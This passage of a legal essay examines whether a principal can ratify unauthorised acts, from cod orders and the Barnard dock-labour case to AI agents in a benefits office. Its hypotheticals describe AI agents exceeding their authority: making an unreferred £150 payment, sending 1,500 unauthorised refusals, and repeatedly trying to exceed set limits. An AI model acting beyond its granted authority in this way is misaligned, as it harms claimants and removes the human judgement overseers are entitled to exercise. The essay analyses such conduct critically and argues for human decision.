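DeMott, in *Ratification*, compares the power to ratify an agent's unauthorized act to an option. Suppose an agent without authority orders 500 kg of cod at £12 a kilo. If the price rises to £15, the owner can ratify the order and save £1,500. If it falls to £9, she can repudiate the order and leave the supplier with fish worth £1,500 less than the agreed price. The longer she can wait, the more valuable her option becomes, at the supplier's expense.

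The law therefore limits how long the principal has to ratify, though the limits vary by country. In the United States, the supplier can withdraw before she ratifies, and she can't ratify once events have made doing so unfair to outsiders. In England, the supplier can't withdraw, but she is expected to ratify within a reasonable time. In Germany, the supplier can demand an answer, and two weeks of silence counts as a refusal. A principal who deals across borders should try to decide within days.

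She must also take the whole transaction. If the agent promised to pay within a week, she can't keep the cod and insist on her usual 30 days. If it lied to get a better price, she has to accept the legal consequences of the lie too.

A principal who ratifies an agent's unauthorized act must know the material facts, and it must be clear what she is agreeing to. DeMott describes a lawyer who settled an injured client's case for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client then got $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money. The court wouldn't accept this without further investigation, since nothing the client had signed included a statement that taking the fund's money would approve the settlement.

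As an important exception to the knowledge rule, a principal who knows she lacks some of the facts can still choose to ratify, but she then takes the risk. In one of the Restatement's examples, an agent buys a chandelier taken from an old building. The principal approves the purchase without inspecting the chandelier, so she can't back out when it turns out to need expensive rewiring.

### A text message that nobody had ordered

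The agent must also have acted, or claimed to act, on the principal's behalf. This condition decided most of the Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), a federal appeals case about an unwanted text message offering a loan. Three payday lenders had bought customer leads from LeadPile, which got them from Click Media. Click Media got some of them from AC Referral, the firm whose campaign produced the text. Flemming Kristensen, who received the text, didn't sue AC Referral. He argued that the other companies had ratified the unlawful texts by accepting their benefits.

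AC Referral had never heard of the lenders or LeadPile. It wasn't their agent and hadn't claimed to be, so they couldn't ratify its texts. AC Referral was Click Media's agent, but Click Media hadn't ratified the texts either, because it didn't know they were unlawful and knew nothing that would have made a reasonable person investigate. Their contract allowed marketing by text and required AC Referral to obey the law, and the court didn't regard ordinary marketing as a warning sign.

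The same reasoning could make it hard to hold anyone responsible for a chain of AI agents. If the benefits office's vendor uses an agent that hires another company's agent, the office may gain from the work of software it has never heard of. Ratification probably wouldn't make the office responsible for that work. But an office that has seen its own agent repeatedly try to exceed its limits is in a weaker position than Click Media, because it has had a warning.

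### Can a program act on anyone's behalf?

An AI agent may fail this condition even when everyone knows whom it works for, because, as Kleinberger (2011) writes, a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense. The restaurant's purchasing software can send an email saying that it acts for the owner, but a court might hold that only a person can make such a claim.

If the software is just the owner's instrument, the order may already be her own act. There would then be nothing to ratify, and she might find the order harder to repudiate. This seems fair to a supplier who had no reason to doubt the order, but it could be harsh on an owner whose software ordered 5,000 kg of cod instead of 50. A court could still help her by applying the ordinary rules on mistakes in contracts, especially if the supplier must have realised something was wrong.

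Some lawyers expect courts to apply ratification anyway. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit writes that a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an AI agent's unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. That would be reasonable, since the principal's consent matters most and she can consent to an act by software as easily as to one by a person.

Until courts settle whether a principal can ratify a deal made by software, a principal who wants to keep the deal shouldn't rely on ratification. She can write to the supplier herself and accept the order on stated terms, which should create a new contract whatever the software's legal status. The new contract may not apply from the date of the original deal, but the two sides can usually agree on a date.

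Some agents don't mention a principal, for instance when they buy through an ordinary marketplace account. A hidden principal can ratify such a purchase under the current Restatement, but not under English law. It is simpler to make the agent state whom it is buying for.

### Whether keeping the benefit counts as consent

A principal can also consent by conduct. Suppose purchasing software orders 40 chairs for the benefits office without authority. If a manager sees the invoice, realises that nobody approved it and lets staff use the chairs for three months, a court could conclude that the office has adopted the purchase. If another program paid the invoice and no person noticed, the office hasn't agreed to the purchase, even though it has had the chairs. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a model jury instruction, quotes a ruling that the principal needs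 knowledge "whether the ratification be express or implied".

Unfortunately, this favours organisations that don't monitor their agents. A manager who reads every alert may ratify an agent's action by doing nothing, while one who never opens them knows too little to ratify it. Other rules reduce this advantage. The supplier may still be able to rely on apparent authority or claim the value of the chairs, and anyone harmed can argue that the office supervised its software carelessly.

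Keeping a benefit is also weak evidence of consent if the principal can't give it back. The office can return chairs, but not a tidier database or the information in a report it has already read. In such cases, it should object in writing as soon as it finds out what the agent did.

Repeated silence can widen the agent's authority. If the office notices ten unauthorised orders and pays for them all without comment, suppliers may reasonably expect it to pay for the eleventh. When the office accepts an unauthorised act, it should record that this was a single exception and that the limit still applies.

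A principal that ratifies an agent's unauthorized act normally gives up its claims against the agent. Software can't be liable to the office, but a vendor might argue that ratifying the act also forgave the vendor's mistake. DeMott notes that American law makes an exception when the principal ratifies only to avoid a loss. The office should still state that it keeps its claims against the vendor.

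Repudiating a transaction doesn't remove responsibility for the harm it caused. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

### Barnard and the missing decision

A restaurant owner can approve almost any purchase she could have made herself, but a public office has only the powers a legislature gave it, and the people affected usually haven't agreed to deal with its agents.

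In April 1950 a group of London lightermen, who carried cargo on barges, refused orders to work on a sugar ship outside their usual hours. Under a statutory scheme, a local board with equal numbers of workers' and employers' representatives could suspend them. The board had left such cases to its port manager and never considered these men's cases itself. The manager suspended them for seven days without pay, before the deadline for their explanations had passed.

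In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the Court of Appeal declared the manager's suspensions unlawful because deciding whether to punish someone was a judicial function, and nothing in the scheme let the board delegate it. The defence suggested that the board could ratify the manager's decisions afterwards. Lord Justice Denning replied that ratification only has the effect of a command given beforehand. Since the board couldn't have told the manager to decide these cases, its later approval had no effect either.

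By the time of the judgment the men had accepted that the orders were lawful, so the board might well have suspended them if it had heard their cases. They had also appealed to the scheme's own tribunal and lost. The suspensions were still invalid. The tribunal could only confirm or cancel a valid suspension, so its decision could not make these suspensions valid.

The board argued that it couldn't consider every report, since by one count there were more than 20,000 a year. Lord Justice Romer answered that the board could take on more members and only had to consider the reports that led to punishment. Denning suggested that pairs of members take turns, a week at a time. The men were entitled to the board's own judgement, however good the port manager was at his job. The House of Lords took the same approach in 1957 in *Vine v National Dock Labour Board*, where a board had left a worker's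 dismissal to a committee.

The men did not find out who had really suspended them until two and a half years later, when the board disclosed its minutes before the trial. Someone who gets an automated refusal is in a similar position, because the letter may carry the office's name even though no officer has seen it. This is another reason to preserve the record.

Some public bodies can still delegate or ratify after *Barnard*. Denning accepted that bodies can often delegate administrative tasks, and a statute can allow them to delegate judicial ones. If a statute lets software refuse benefits, his objection no longer applies. The office then has to consider whether its approval would come in time.

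### Four months too late

The US Federal Election Commission sued a political fund of the National Rifle Association and lost on appeal. It had until 20 January 1994 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, and it filed two days early. But it needed permission from the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer in that court, who did not give it until 26 May.

In *Federal Election Commission v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the case because the Solicitor General had approved the Commission's request for review too late. Whoever ratifies an act must have been able to do it themselves, both when the agent acted and when they ratify it. By May, when the Solicitor General gave his approval, the deadline had passed and he could no longer have filed the request himself. Accepting his approval would have let him extend a legal deadline whenever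 he liked. The Court also cited an Arizona case in which a city council tried and failed to ratify a police officer's dismissal after the officer had sued over it.

Some courts are less strict. A case note from Old Square Chambers, a group of British barristers, reports that an employment tribunal claim could survive even though it was ratified after the time limit, provided it had legal effect when it was issued. The American rule is better where an office wants to use ratification against an individual. Suppose claimants have a month to appeal, and the agent sends an unauthorised refusal on 3 March. If the office could ratify the refusal on 10 April with effect from 3 March, the claimant's time to appeal would have run out before anyone with authority had refused the claim.

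There are good reasons to let a public office ratify an unauthorized payment more readily than an unauthorized refusal. Backdating can be fair to a supplier who wanted a contract in March and now gets one. But the claimant never wanted the refusal, and backdating it takes away money and perhaps his appeal. The legislature also chose who could refuse him, partly for his protection, so the office can't waive that choice on his behalf.

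### The overpayment

The woman who received an extra £150 had written that her daughter was in hospital and that visiting was expensive. Suppose the law lets the office add up to £150 a month for exceptional costs. The agent read her letter and added the full amount, although its grant of authority required it to refer such choices to an officer.

The office may be able to ratify this payment, because it had the power to make it on Saturday and still has that power on Monday. An officer can read the letter, check the facts and approve the whole amount without leaving anyone worse off. If the law reserves this choice for an officer, Denning's reasoning would rule out ratification, but the officer could make a new award and backdate it if the statute allows. Romer thought that even an irregular delegation did the dock workers no harm where no punishment followed. That applies even more clearly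 to someone who has received money.

If the agent had added £250, the office could not adopt the last £100, because nobody there had the power to pay it. It would have to treat that £100 as an overpayment and decide whether to recover it. The recipient told the truth and may have spent the money on train fares, so the office should let her keep it if the law permits.

The officer shouldn't approve the payment just because the money has already been sent. If the letter was about a different month, or the woman's costs were only £60, the proper award is smaller. Awarding more because of the agent's mistake would be unfair to claimants whose files went to an officer.

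### The refusal

The man received a letter refusing his claim because his savings were £400 over the limit. The office should promptly tell him that the letter has no effect and restart his payments. An officer should then reconsider the claim, starting from the documents rather than the agent's letter, and ask him about the savings, because some of the money may belong to his mother.

If the officer also refuses the claim, her decision should carry the date she made it, and the claimant should get a full month from then to appeal. The office may have paid him for a few extra weeks. It should bear that cost because the mistake was its own, and it shouldn't try to recover the money by treating the first letter as valid. If the missing payment led to a £35 bank charge, the office should cover that as well.

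This is the right course even if the statute would have let the agent refuse him. To ratify the refusal properly, an officer would have to learn the material facts, which takes about as long as deciding the claim. The office would save almost no work and would gain only an earlier date for the refusal, which is the part of ratification most likely to harm him.

### Approving 1,500 refusals in one click

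Suppose the agent has sent a whole month's refusals and reductions without authority. A manager opens a screen that lists 1,500 reference numbers above an "approve all" button. She can see the total saving and the most common reasons, and she clicks the button.

She doesn't know the material facts of any of these cases. She hasn't seen the payslips or the claimants' explanations, and she couldn't say why the agent refused a particular person. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, another model jury instruction, calls for "a conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of the relevant events. Her click was conscious, but she knew only a total. Officers would need 375 hours to consider 1,500 files properly.

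Even if the manager knowingly took a risk by approving the refusals without reading the files, as the buyer of the chandelier did, she can't accept that risk on behalf of the claimants who would lose their income. At the 3% error rate assumed earlier, about 45 of the refusals are wrong. Her willingness to take the risk might be enough if she had approved 1,500 orders for stationery, because the office would pay for any bad ones.

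Checking a sample wouldn't solve the problem. If officers read 75 of the files and find them all correct, they still haven't checked those of the other 1,425 claimants. The dock labour board was in a similar position, since it received summaries of punishments its manager had already imposed.

One click is fine if officers have already considered each file and the button only records their decisions. It is also fine for repudiating all 1,500 letters. Some people would then get money they don't qualify for until an officer reaches their file, but nobody would lose an income because of a decision no officer made.
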